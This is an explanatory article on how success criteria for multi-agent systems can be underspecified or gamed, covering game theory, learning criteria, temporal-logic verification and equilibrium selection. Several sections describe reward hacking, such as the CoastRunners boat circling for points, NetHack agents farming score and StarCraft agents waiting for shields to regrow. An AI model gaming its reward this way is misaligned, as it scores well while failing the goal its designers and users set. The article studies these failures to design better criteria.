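# Underspecified and gameable success criteria in multi-agent systems

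## What does success mean when several agents act at once?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, usually programs or machines, that act in one environment, so the results of each one's actions depend partly on what the others do. Examples include robots that share the aisles of a warehouse, trading programs in one market, self-driving cars on one road, and language models that split a coding job. Whoever builds or hires such a system has to write a *success criterion*, a rule for which of the system's outcomes or behaviours count as success, and how much each counts.

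Success criteria go wrong in two main ways. A criterion is underspecified if outcomes the designer values differently can satisfy it equally well. It is gameable if agents can score highly on it without achieving what the designer wanted. Both faults occur with a single agent, but they are harder to avoid with several, because the designer has to score a joint result, divide rewards among separate decision-makers and, often, answer to several people who want different things.

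### Agents, policies and games

An agent is anything that takes in information about its environment and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

The standard mathematical model of several agents acting over time is the *stochastic game*. At each step, the environment is in some state, and each agent picks an action at the same time. The state and the combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the process repeats until the game ends. In a more realistic version, each agent sees only part of the state, as a driver sees nearby traffic but nothing around the corner. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to increase the total reward it can expect.

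A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Success in this model formally means following a policy with the highest expected total reward. Several policies may be optimal, but they all give the agent the same expected total.

With two agents there are two totals, and much depends on how they are related. Under a *team reward*, every agent receives the full score for the joint result. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most situations of practical interest lie between these extremes, in what game theorists call *mixed-motive games*, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first.

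A team reward only partly reduces the multi-agent case to the single-agent one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that a game with a shared payoff is a Markov decision process for a central planner that picks everybody's actions, with each combination of individual actions treated as a single action. Garrido-Merchán calls the same claim "silently false" for agents that each choose for themselves. The best achievable value is the same in both cases, but the Markov decision process does not specify which of several equally good combinations the agents will separately aim for.

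### Four things that people call the objective

Engineers use the word "objective" for at least four things. The *goal* is what the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *success criterion* is the written rule for the whole system. The *reward* is the number that each agent receives, and training fits the agent's policy only to that number. The *metric* is what someone computes afterwards to report how well the system did.

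Suppose a retailer wants customers to get the right goods promptly. Its engineers write down "complete as many orders per shift as possible". To train the robots they give each one a point for every order it delivers. Then, to persuade the management, they report the mean number of orders per hour over a few hundred simulated shifts. Each step away from the goal opens a gap:

- The robots can raise the number of completed orders by filling the small ones and leaving one large order on the shelf until Friday. The criterion has parted from the goal.
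- A robot that earns points only for its own deliveries has no reason to back out of an aisle to let another pass, even where backing out would raise the shift's total. The reward has parted from the criterion.
- The mean over simulated shifts can look healthy although one shift in fifty ends in a jam, and the simulator may contain no dropped parcels at all. The metric has parted from everything before it.

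Such gaps are common in practice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, many of them first-hand, of AI systems that reached unexpected solutions. One concerns NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents succeed at this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there. They raised the score, which was a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for the goal, without getting nearer to the amulet.

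A second case in the collection comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used test of cooperation in which two armies fight and a separate agent controls each unit. Success means defeating the enemy army. To give the agents feedback during the battle, the designers rewarded damage, which they measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. But the shields of one type of enemy, the Protoss, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed, wait for the shields to recover, and then damage them again. The problem was the reward, which tracks victory only as long as damage lasts; the success criterion itself was sound. The choice of metric also matters, because counting battles won would expose the trick, while totaling damage dealt would hide it.

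### Two cars and two roads

Agents' rewards can diverge from the success criterion even when every agent is competent and the scoring contains no mistakes. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a small example in its study of agents that act on behalf of people or organisations, called *principals*. Two self-driving cars, each with a passenger, choose between the Autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car receives a payoff of 6 on route A and 2 on route B. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. Each cell below lists car 1's payoff, car 2's payoff and the average of the two.

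| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 (average 3) | 6, 2 (average 4) |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 (average 4) | 0, 0 (average 0) |

If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 by taking A and 2 by taking B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 by taking A and 0 by taking B. So A is better for car 1 whatever car 2 does, and by symmetry A is better for car 2. Both take A, the Autobahn, and average 3, although they would have averaged 4 by splitting up.

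The outcome in which both cars take A is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies (game theory's term for policies) from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it is not necessarily good for the group. If one car moved from A to B, the average payoff would rise from 3 to 4, but that car's own payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

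To call the equilibrium worse for the pair, one needs a *welfare function*, a formula that combines the payoffs of all parties into one number. Sourbut and colleagues use the average,

w = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where uᵢ is the payoff to party i and n is the number of parties. They remark that their concepts do not depend heavily on this choice. The verdict on the two cars does, however. A common alternative, the egalitarian welfare function, scores an outcome by its smallest payoff. On that formula the crowded Autobahn scores 3 and the split scores only 2, so the cars have already reached the best outcome there is.

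Mathematics does not determine which welfare function to use. *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, 2024) gives the example of two bands of hunters who can catch a mammoth only together. Whether they share the meat equally or one band takes nearly all of it, everyone may be better off than if the bands hunted apart. Which split counts as best depends on how much weight the welfare function gives each band. Writing a success criterion for a system that serves several parties therefore includes choosing those weights.

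A reasonable criterion also can't require more than the agents can achieve together. Each car's favourite outcome is to be alone on the Autobahn, which both cannot have at once. Those two outcomes average 6, but the most the pair can average is 4. A designer who measured the cars against 6 would blame them for a shortfall that no policy could remove.

The payoffs so far have been the cars', but the passengers may want something else. A passenger might prefer the sea view, while the car takes the Autobahn because its payoff depends on speed and comfort. Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of control and the congestion a problem of cooperation, and they construct measures of alignment and capability for each. In the terms used above, the passengers' wishes are the goals and the cars' payoffs are the rewards. If the goals and rewards differ, perfect coordination between the cars would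 not remove the difference.

### The boat that never finished

*Specification gaming* is scoring well on a criterion while failing the goal behind it. When the criterion is a training reward, researchers often call it *reward hacking*. The best-known case has only one learning agent. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

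The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The same score therefore served as the success criterion, the reward and the metric, so none of these could be used to catch an error in another. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark result would have thought the boat was an excellent racer.

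*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places the mistake in the description of the task, not in the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. It treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps and meant to guide a learner towards the final result. Such rewards can change which policy is best. One safe form rewards progress and subtracts the same amount for lost ground, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall (leaving aside any discount on later rewards), whereas the targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap.

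Dharna and colleagues also conclude that nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment. If the targets had been in slightly different places, or there had been no lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle for ever under the same scoring rule. A weak algorithm may also stay close to the intended behaviour because it never discovers the loophole that a stronger one finds, so Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

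### Open questions that nobody exploits

The score in the boat race could rank any run against any other, but it ranked circling above racing. An *underspecified criterion* instead produces ties between outcomes that differ in ways the designer cares about. The definition counts only differences the designer cares about, because every usable criterion leaves something open. A retailer who does not mind which robot fetches which parcel does not need to specify it.

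In the car example, the designer might want the highest average payoff and write exactly that as the criterion. The average is 4 whether car 1 takes the Autobahn and car 2 the beachfront, or the other way round. It is still 4 every day if one car gets 6 and the other gets 2 every morning for a year. If the designer would have wanted the cars to take turns, the criterion is underspecified, even though no agent has exploited anything and the score is as high as it can go.

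Silence about who goes where can also lower the score. Give both cars a team reward equal to the average, so that neither has a selfish reason to crowd the Autobahn. Each now wants to split up, but neither knows which of them should take the beachfront. If each expects the other to give way, both take A and they score 3; if both give way, they score 0. Now let the cars run the same program, with no means of communicating, and let each independently take A with probability p. The expected score is

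3p² + 4 · 2p(1 − p) = 8p − 5p²,

which is highest at p = 0.8, where it equals 3.2. Two identical cars with no conflict of interest therefore fall short of 4, for want of a convention as trivial as "the car with the lower number plate takes A".

Underspecification and gaming sometimes occur together. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A stacked block and an overturned block both have a raised bottom face, so the reward left unspecified which one the designers wanted, and the arm learned the easier one. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one.

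Adding a missing condition works for the Lego blocks, and a rule about turns would work for the cars. A tie-breaker could not have helped with the boat, because circling the lagoon earned more points than finishing the race.

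## Can success be stated without saying how to reach it?

A rule such as "finish the race ahead of the other boats" leaves an agent free to choose its own route around the course. This freedom is the main reason to use a success criterion, because a designer who already knew the best method could program it directly. The freedom is harder to grant when there are several agents, because how well one agent's method works depends on the methods of the others. For decades, many researchers instead began by inventing a learning procedure, then let copies of it play each other and asked afterwards what it had achieved.

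### Procedures looking for a purpose

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, objected to this habit after reviewing the work on learning in game theory and artificial intelligence. One of the oldest procedures they discuss is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. An agent that uses it counts the opponent's past moves, assumes the opponent will keep playing them at the same frequencies, and plays the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has played rock twice, paper twice and scissors once, the agent assumes probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. It then plays paper, which at those probabilities wins twice as often as it loses.

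Theorists proved that the frequencies of play under such a procedure approach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games and a few other classes, but not in all games. Shoham and colleagues questioned why this convergence matters, since two cars that both take the Autobahn are in equilibrium even though other route choices would be better for them on average. Shoham and colleagues called taking an arbitrary learning rule and checking whether it converges "not well motivated". Fudenberg and Levine (2007), economists whose own results the survey covers, agreed in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning* that the exercise is pointless.

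Behind the confusion Shoham and colleagues found five research agendas, each with its own idea of success.

| Agenda | What the researcher is after | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | A way to calculate some property of a game, such as an equilibrium | The procedure arrives at the right answer |
| Descriptive | A model of how people, animals or organisations learn | The model behaves as they do, for instance in laboratory experiments |
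| Normative | Learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another | No agent would gain by switching to a different rule |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | Decentralised control of one system | The joint policy achieves a high value at a low cost in computation, communication and learning time |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | An effective agent in a world of independent agents | The agent earns a high reward against a stated class of opponents |

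The same theorem can count as a success in one row and be irrelevant in another. For example, fictitious play converges in zero-sum games, so it is a usable but slow way to compute an equilibrium. The result is not evidence that people learn that way, or that a program that does will earn much. Only the fourth row scores a whole system for its designer. The fifth scores one agent, and most of the formal criteria belong in that row.

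Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, accepted the call for clarity but doubted that the agendas stay separate, comparing the field to a stew in which every ingredient has taken on the flavour of the rest. Their more substantial objection concerns the fourth row, where Shoham and colleagues saw little use for equilibrium analysis because the agents cannot depart from their program. Tuyls and Parsons gave the school run as a counterexample. Each parent wants only to get their own children to school quickly, and there is no team reward, yet the parents may well end up sharing the driving. From a distance this looks like distributed control of cars and parental time, and equilibrium analysis is the way to predict which arrangement the parents will settle into. They are right about that, but the criterion for success is separate from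 the prediction. The neighbours can want every child at school by nine with as few car journeys as possible, and then compare the predicted arrangement with that goal.

Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought the discussion leaned too heavily on game theory. In simulated robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, sees only part of the field and makes a decision ten times a second. Soccer can in principle be modeled as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding its equilibria with the methods of the time. Stone also pointed to spectrum auctions, where rules based on simplified models had repeatedly led to mechanisms that bidders could exploit. Soccer is still a good example of a success criterion that doesn't depend on the theory, because we can count goals without computing an equilibrium.

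### Guarantees that came before the algorithm

A minority of researchers did write the criterion first. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a good test of their proposals. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here come from Powers and Shoham's *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, with the row player's payoff listed first.

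| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. An agent's score for the repeated game is its average payoff per round.

The least demanding criterion is *safety*. An agent is safe if its average payoff is at least its *security value*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In this game the security value is 1, since a defector never gets less. Safety specifies a payoff without specifying how to reach it, as a criterion should. It is also easy to meet, since an agent that always defects is safe even if its partner would have cooperated.

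Fudenberg and Levine had proposed something stronger in 1995 under the name *universal consistency*, which is equivalent to what computer scientists call *no regret*. After t rounds, an agent's regret for an action a is the amount by which it would have been better off playing a every time:

r(a) = Σ [R(a, oₖ) − R(sₖ, oₖ)], summed over rounds k = 1 to t.

Here sₖ is what the agent did in round k, oₖ is what the others did, and R is the agent's payoff. The agent has no regret if, against every possible opponent, the largest of these sums, divided by t, shrinks to zero or below as t grows. Many algorithms meet this condition. One, as Shoham and colleagues describe it, chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, counting negative regrets as zero.

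Like safety, the formula seems neutral about methods, but against Tit-for-Tat it passes an agent that always defects and fails one that always cooperates, even though the cooperator earns almost three times as many points. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 points a round, or 300 in 100 rounds. Defecting against the same hundred cooperative moves would have earned 400, so the agent's average regret is 1 however long the game lasts, and it fails the test. An agent that always defects earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103. Cooperating against the same sequence of opponent moves would have earned 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the defector has no regret and passes.

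A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this. With these payoffs, cooperating earns exactly one point less than defecting in any round, either 3 instead of 4 or 0 instead of 1. The average regret for not having defected therefore equals the share of rounds in which the agent cooperated. Requiring that regret to approach zero means requiring the share of cooperative rounds to approach zero, even though the rule doesn't mention cooperation.

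The problem is treating the opponent's moves as a fixed record. Tit-for-Tat was replying to the agent, and would have moved differently against a different one. Shoham and colleagues draw the general lesson that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several learners. Fudenberg and Levine reply that this depends on the setting. When players are paired randomly and anonymously from a population that is large relative to their patience, an agent's behaviour today rarely affects how others treat it later, so playing for the present round is close to optimal. Treating the opponent's moves as fixed is a fair approximation there, but it is badly wrong for two firms that deal with each other every week.

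Regret can also use a better comparison. Chang and Kaelbling (2005), in *Hedged learning*, measure it against whole strategies tailored to possible opponents, over longer stretches of play. Measured that way, the permanent defector's regret includes the 197 more points it would have earned by cooperating from the start. Chang and Kaelbling also state that when agents' interests conflict, no single learning algorithm is optimal against every opponent, a limit that no criterion can remove. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, replaced regret with a measure he called disappointment, aiming for near-optimal behaviour within a handful of encounters.

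### Settling down as a requirement

*Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) set out two conditions for learning among other learners. Shoham and colleagues believed these were the first formal criterion for such learning in artificial intelligence. *Rationality* means that if the other players settle on fixed policies, the learner settles on a best response to them. *Convergence* means that the learner always settles on a fixed policy. A fixed, or stationary, policy chooses with the same probabilities in every round, regardless of what has happened before. Bowling and Veloso's algorithm follows the maxim "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". They proved that it is rational and found in experiments on several games that it converges.

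If two copies of a learner satisfy both conditions, each must end up playing a best response to the other, so together they play a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each then earns 1 point per round, whereas two Tit-for-Tat players earn 3 each.

The game of Chicken exposes the cost of convergence itself. Each player dares or yields. If both dare they get nothing, if both yield they get 2 each, and if only one dares, the darer gets 4 and the other 1. Two players who take turns at daring average 2.5. If both instead dare with the same fixed probability p, each can expect

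2 + p − 3p²,

which never exceeds about 2.08. The only such p that is also an equilibrium is 2/3, and it yields 1.33. Taking turns beats all of this, but a player who takes turns never settles on a fixed policy, so convergence rules it out.

Powers and Shoham pointed out that both conditions restrict how the agent plays but not what it earns. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, add that an agent gets no guarantee if even one opponent keeps changing its behaviour, so a cunning opponent could exploit it. Both conditions also describe only the long run, so an agent can meet them and still do arbitrarily badly for any finite time.

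### Naming the opponents

Powers and colleagues then proposed a criterion in terms of payoffs. The designer first names a target set of opponents. In a two-player game, after an initial period of exploration, the algorithm must with high probability meet three conditions, each up to a small margin ε:

- *Targeted optimality*: against an opponent from the target set, the average payoff is at least that of a best response.
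- *Auto-compatibility*: against a copy of itself, the pair's average payoffs are Pareto efficient, which means that no other outcome would be better for one player and at least as good for the other.
- *Safety*: against anybody else, the average payoff is at least the security value.

If the target set contains all opponents who react only to the last few rounds, it includes Tit-for-Tat. The best response to Tit-for-Tat is to keep cooperating, so the agent has to earn about 3. If the target set contains only opponents with fixed policies, it excludes Tit-for-Tat, and the agent needs to earn only 1. The criterion no longer prescribes a method, but the designer has to say which opponents the agent will meet, and Chang and Kaelbling's limit makes some statement of this kind unavoidable.

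Powers and colleagues show why the criterion needs an exploration period by imagining two opponents. One cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. The other cooperates until the agent first *cooperates*, then defects forever. The agent cannot tell them apart before its first move, and the wrong move permanently loses it the 3 or 4 points a round it could have had, so no agent can do its best against both. The criterion therefore requires only the best result still possible after exploration, which is reasonable in a game but less so where an early mistake destroys something.

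Auto-compatibility doesn't specify how the players divide the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two copies of an algorithm could agree to repeat a cycle of three rounds in which the second player always cooperates and the first cooperates only once. This is Pareto efficient and safe for both players, but the first averages 3.67 and the second averages 1.

Safety conflicts with another desirable property, that no user should gain by replacing the algorithm with a different one. Powers and colleagues show this with Chicken. If a player knows that its opponent will secure at least 1 against anybody, it can dare in every round. The safe opponent can then get its 1 only by yielding, and the player who dares gets 4. So two safe algorithms can never be best responses to each other in this game. The effect also appeared in a computer tournament across many types of game. Powers and Shoham's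 earlier algorithm, which satisfied a similar set of conditions, earned more than its rivals against every opponent except itself. Against the algorithm itself, a fixed "bully" strategy earned more, because the algorithm always yielded to it in games like Chicken.

### Properties of the whole run

All of these criteria are numbers for a single agent to reach. Much of what a designer wants from a group of machines has a different form: no two robots ever occupy the same square, and every order is eventually delivered. Computer scientists write such conditions in *temporal logic*, which adds expressions for time to ordinary logic. In the most common version, linear temporal logic, a formula is true or false of a *run*, the endless sequence of states through which the whole system passes. The main expressions are:

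- G p: p is true in every state from now on.
- F p: p is true in some state, now or later.
- X p: p is true in the next state.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

If c means "two robots are on the same square", the formula G ¬c forbids collisions. G (ordered → F delivered) means that a delivery follows every order. Neither formula specifies which robot moves where or how the robots' programs work.

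The usual way to test a system against such a formula is *model checking*, in which a program searches a finite model of the system for a run that breaks the formula. This suits a machine whose parts all belong to one designer. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) argues that it misses much of what matters when the agents act for different principals, because it treats runs that no sensible group of agents would produce the same as any others. The paper gives the example of eBay, where auctions close at a fixed time and many bidders wait until the last possible moment to bid, a tactic known as sniping. A list of everything bidders could do includes sniping among countless other patterns, and explaining why to expect sniping requires adding what the bidders want.

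*Rational verification* therefore takes three inputs: a model M of the system, the preferences of every agent, and a formula φ. Write σ for a choice of one strategy per agent and ρ(σ) for the run that results. There are two questions to ask:

- Does φ hold in *some* equilibrium? That is, does M have a Nash equilibrium σ such that ρ(σ) satisfies φ?
- Does φ hold in *all* equilibria? That is, does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for every Nash equilibrium σ of M?

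*Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that separates success from the way to reach it. Two delivery robots share a floor three squares wide and two deep. They start in the two lower corners, and each has to reach the upper corner on the opposite side. A robot moves one square at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and may not stand still. It loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for arriving. The shortest trip takes two moves, through either the lower or the upper middle square, and leaves the robot with 3 − 2 = 1 point.

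| | Robot 2 through the lower square | Robot 2 through the upper square |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 through the lower square** | 1, 1 (collision) | 1, 1 (safe) |
| **Robot 1 through the upper square** | 1, 1 (safe) | 1, 1 (collision) |

No robot can do better than 1, so all four combinations are Nash equilibria. G ¬c holds in two of these equilibria, but not in all of them.

Which answer matters depends on who selects the equilibrium. A designer who can install a traffic rule, such as "robot 1 takes the lower square", needs only the first answer, because neither robot gains by breaking the rule if the other follows it. If the robots come from two companies that don't communicate, the designer needs the second answer. If that fails, one remedy is to change the robots' rewards, a topic that belongs with the design of rules for self-interested agents.

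Wooldridge and colleagues deny that there is any single standard for judging a multi-agent system as a whole. In their view, each agent has its own standard and is correct if it rationally pursues its principal's aims. Two robots that meet head-on in the middle square are then both correct. This does not help the owner of the floor, who has a standard for the whole system and can state it in φ.

The owner can write a precise formula that is still the wrong one. In a longer version of the example, the robots shuttle back and forth forever, and Gutierrez and colleagues define a bad run as one in which the robots share a square infinitely often, written G F c. A run with a thousand collisions in the first month and none afterwards is not bad by that definition, even though it violates G ¬c.

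### What an equilibrium check can promise

A property holds trivially in all equilibria when there are none, so a careful verifier also checks that at least one exists. Part of *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) deals with a related case, in which the designer fixes one agent's strategy and asks whether a property holds under every rational response by the others. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) justifies this weaker requirement on the grounds that designers usually need a system to behave correctly only when the agents around it follow their own objectives. Whether the property holds then depends on what "rational" means. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium excludes empty threats because its strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In some games with long-run average payoffs,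 no subgame-perfect response exists, so Brice instead requires the property to hold against every response that is as close to rational as the game allows.

Finding the answers takes a lot of computation. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) built a tool called EVE. Given a description of the agents, a temporal-logic goal for each and a claim about the whole system, EVE checks whether the claim holds in some equilibrium or in every one. In the worst case, the running time of any such tool grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. At n = 5, this already exceeds four billion. When there are more than two agents and they see only part of the state, no algorithm can settle the question in general.

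Agents also might not play an equilibrium at all. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose at random with equal odds, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Shoham and colleagues observe that nobody wins a tournament that way; the winner of a 495-player event in Toronto in 2005 credited reading opponents' minds. Fudenberg and Levine object that we should look at whether the the whole crowd's play resembles an equilibrium, rather than at the winner's strategy. Even if it does, a proof about all equilibria covers only equilibria, so it may not apply to the two particular robots in an owner's warehouse.

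The method is even harder to apply to language-model agents, because nobody has a small, complete model of what such an agent might write next. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) uses a much lighter method, in which software sits between agents that communicate through the A2A messaging protocol and checks their messages against concrete rules during the negotiation. This gives up any proof about all possible negotiations in exchange for a check fast enough for live use.

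Checks of this kind work better for some formulas than for others. A log is enough to show when an agent breaks the rule against making a new offer after accepting one. But if the rule is that every offer eventually receives an answer, a monitor can't enforce it until someone replaces "eventually" with a deadline, because the answer may still be coming. Two agents can also obey every rule about messages and still agree on a price that neither principal would have accepted.

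### When the route is part of the goal

When part of the goal concerns conduct, as rules about messages do, the success criterion has to include the method as well as the result. The robots' payoffs cover only moves and arrivals, so all four combinations of routes get the same perfect score, even though the owner objects to what happens on the way. Any criterion based only on final results, such as parcels delivered or points won, gives a forbidden route the same score as a permitted one.

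The rules of those rock-paper-scissors tournaments do this openly. Winning two games out of three is a condition on the outcome, and players may use any method to guess the opponent's next throw. But the organisers disqualify anyone who throws dynamite, lightning or a Texas longhorn. The disqualification matters as much as the list of banned throws, because a player who wanted to win would have no reason to avoid dynamite if the organisers merely disapproved of it. Similarly, robots that receive the same reward either way have no reason to avoid each other.

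Bowling and Veloso's convergence is a rule about conduct, the kind of rule Powers and Shoham rejected, but whether it belongs in the criterion depends on why the designer wants it. Someone who sends an agent to play Chicken for points has no reason to object to taking turns, so for that user convergence is only a guess about how to succeed. A hospital may want its delivery robots to keep to settled routes, even if varying them would be faster, because the staff have to know where to expect them. In that case convergence is part of the goal and belongs in the criterion. A designer can test any proposed rule of conduct by asking whether breaking it would still matter if the results were just as good.

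A rule that passes this test can be written into the criterion as a penalty or as a prohibition. Suppose a shelf blocks the lower middle square of the robots' floor, so that both shortest routes cross the upper middle square. Suppose also that a robot leaves the floor once it has delivered. The owner deducts f points from each robot for a collision. If both go straight ahead, each earns 1 − f. A robot that steps into the upper corner on its own side to let the other go first, and follows from there, needs three moves and earns 0. If f is below 1, both robots go straight ahead and collide, because 1 − f is more than 0.

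A prohibition, G ¬c, rules out that bargain. One robot goes first and the other waits, taking the three-move route. But at the second step, the waiting robot moves from its corner into the middle square while the other moves from the middle into that corner. They run into each other, yet the formula is true because they are never on the same square. The owner has to forbid exchanging squares as well. With that rule added, the waiting robot steps aside, steps back and then crosses, which takes four moves and leaves it with −1.

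## What do common criteria leave undecided?

If the owner of the robots' floor forbids collisions and swapping squares, the rule still leaves open which robot crosses first and which waits, even when nobody games it. Both orders are good outcomes, and an owner who only counts safe deliveries has no reason to prefer either. But the two programs have to choose different roles, and if the robots belong to different companies, each company would like the other's robot to wait.

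### Right answers that do not fit together

*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of choosing among Nash equilibria when a game has several. In two-player zero-sum games such as chess, the choice doesn't matter, because any optimal strategy for White does equally well against every optimal strategy for Black. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the choice does matter in cooperative games, and gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives payoffs that fit this example, in which both robots receive the same payoff.

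| | Left | Right | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Slow** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs of choices reach the maximum score of 2, so either pair meets a criterion that requires the highest score. If robots from many such pairs are mixed, half trained to go left and half to go right, each robot meets one trained the same way half the time and crashes the other half, for an average of 0. Robots that always slow down average 1, although none would have passed the original test.

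*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that game theory alone does not predict which equilibrium players will reach. People often coordinate by choosing *focal points*, options that stand out because they are unique, central or extreme, or because of what everybody knows about them. Two friends who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet, though they couldn't work out the place from a payoff table. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed a general rule for selecting an equilibrium, but Treutlein and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute for large games.

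Some common learning methods provably converge if they start close to a stable equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) points out that this does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that accounts for its partners' learning is more likely to reach a target equilibrium, but someone still has to choose the target.

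Welfare losses from choosing a worse equilibrium can accumulate indefinitely. *DICE* (2026) considers two equilibria whose welfare differs by Δ, and a learning process that selects the worse one with probability at least p in every round. The expected loss after T rounds is at least pΔT. If the difference is 1 point and the probability is 10 per cent, the expected loss after 1,000 rounds is at least 100 points, even though the agents are in equilibrium in every round.

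### Ten levers and a card game

The usual way to train cooperating agents is *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with the partners it will have in the test. *Cross-play* pairs agents that trained separately. The gap between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores shows how much of its success depends on the partners it trained with.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show what a self-play score leaves undecided. Two players each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. In self-play, a pair learns to pull one of the nine and scores 1. Two agents from separate training runs will probably have settled on different levers, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth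 lever, but self-play never teaches this because a pair trained together can score 1.

The nine levers are *symmetric*, meaning that we can swap their labels without changing the game. Agents therefore score the same whether they both pull lever 4 or both pull lever 7, and which lever they settle on is a matter of chance. If one agent happens to pull lever 4 slightly more often early in training, its partner gains by pulling lever 4 too, which in turn makes lever 4 better for the first agent. The pair ends up getting a perfect score by following a private convention.

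Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, takes away the benefit of such conventions during training. Write J(π¹, π²) for the expected score when the two players use policies π¹ and π², and φ for a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all such relabellings φ.

The program shuffles the labels separately for each player in every training episode. An agent that always pulls lever 4 faces a partner whose "lever 4" may be any of the nine interchangeable levers, so it scores 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is unique, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and pulling it scores 0.9. In the swerving robots game, the same calculation gives 0 for always going left and 1 for slowing down.

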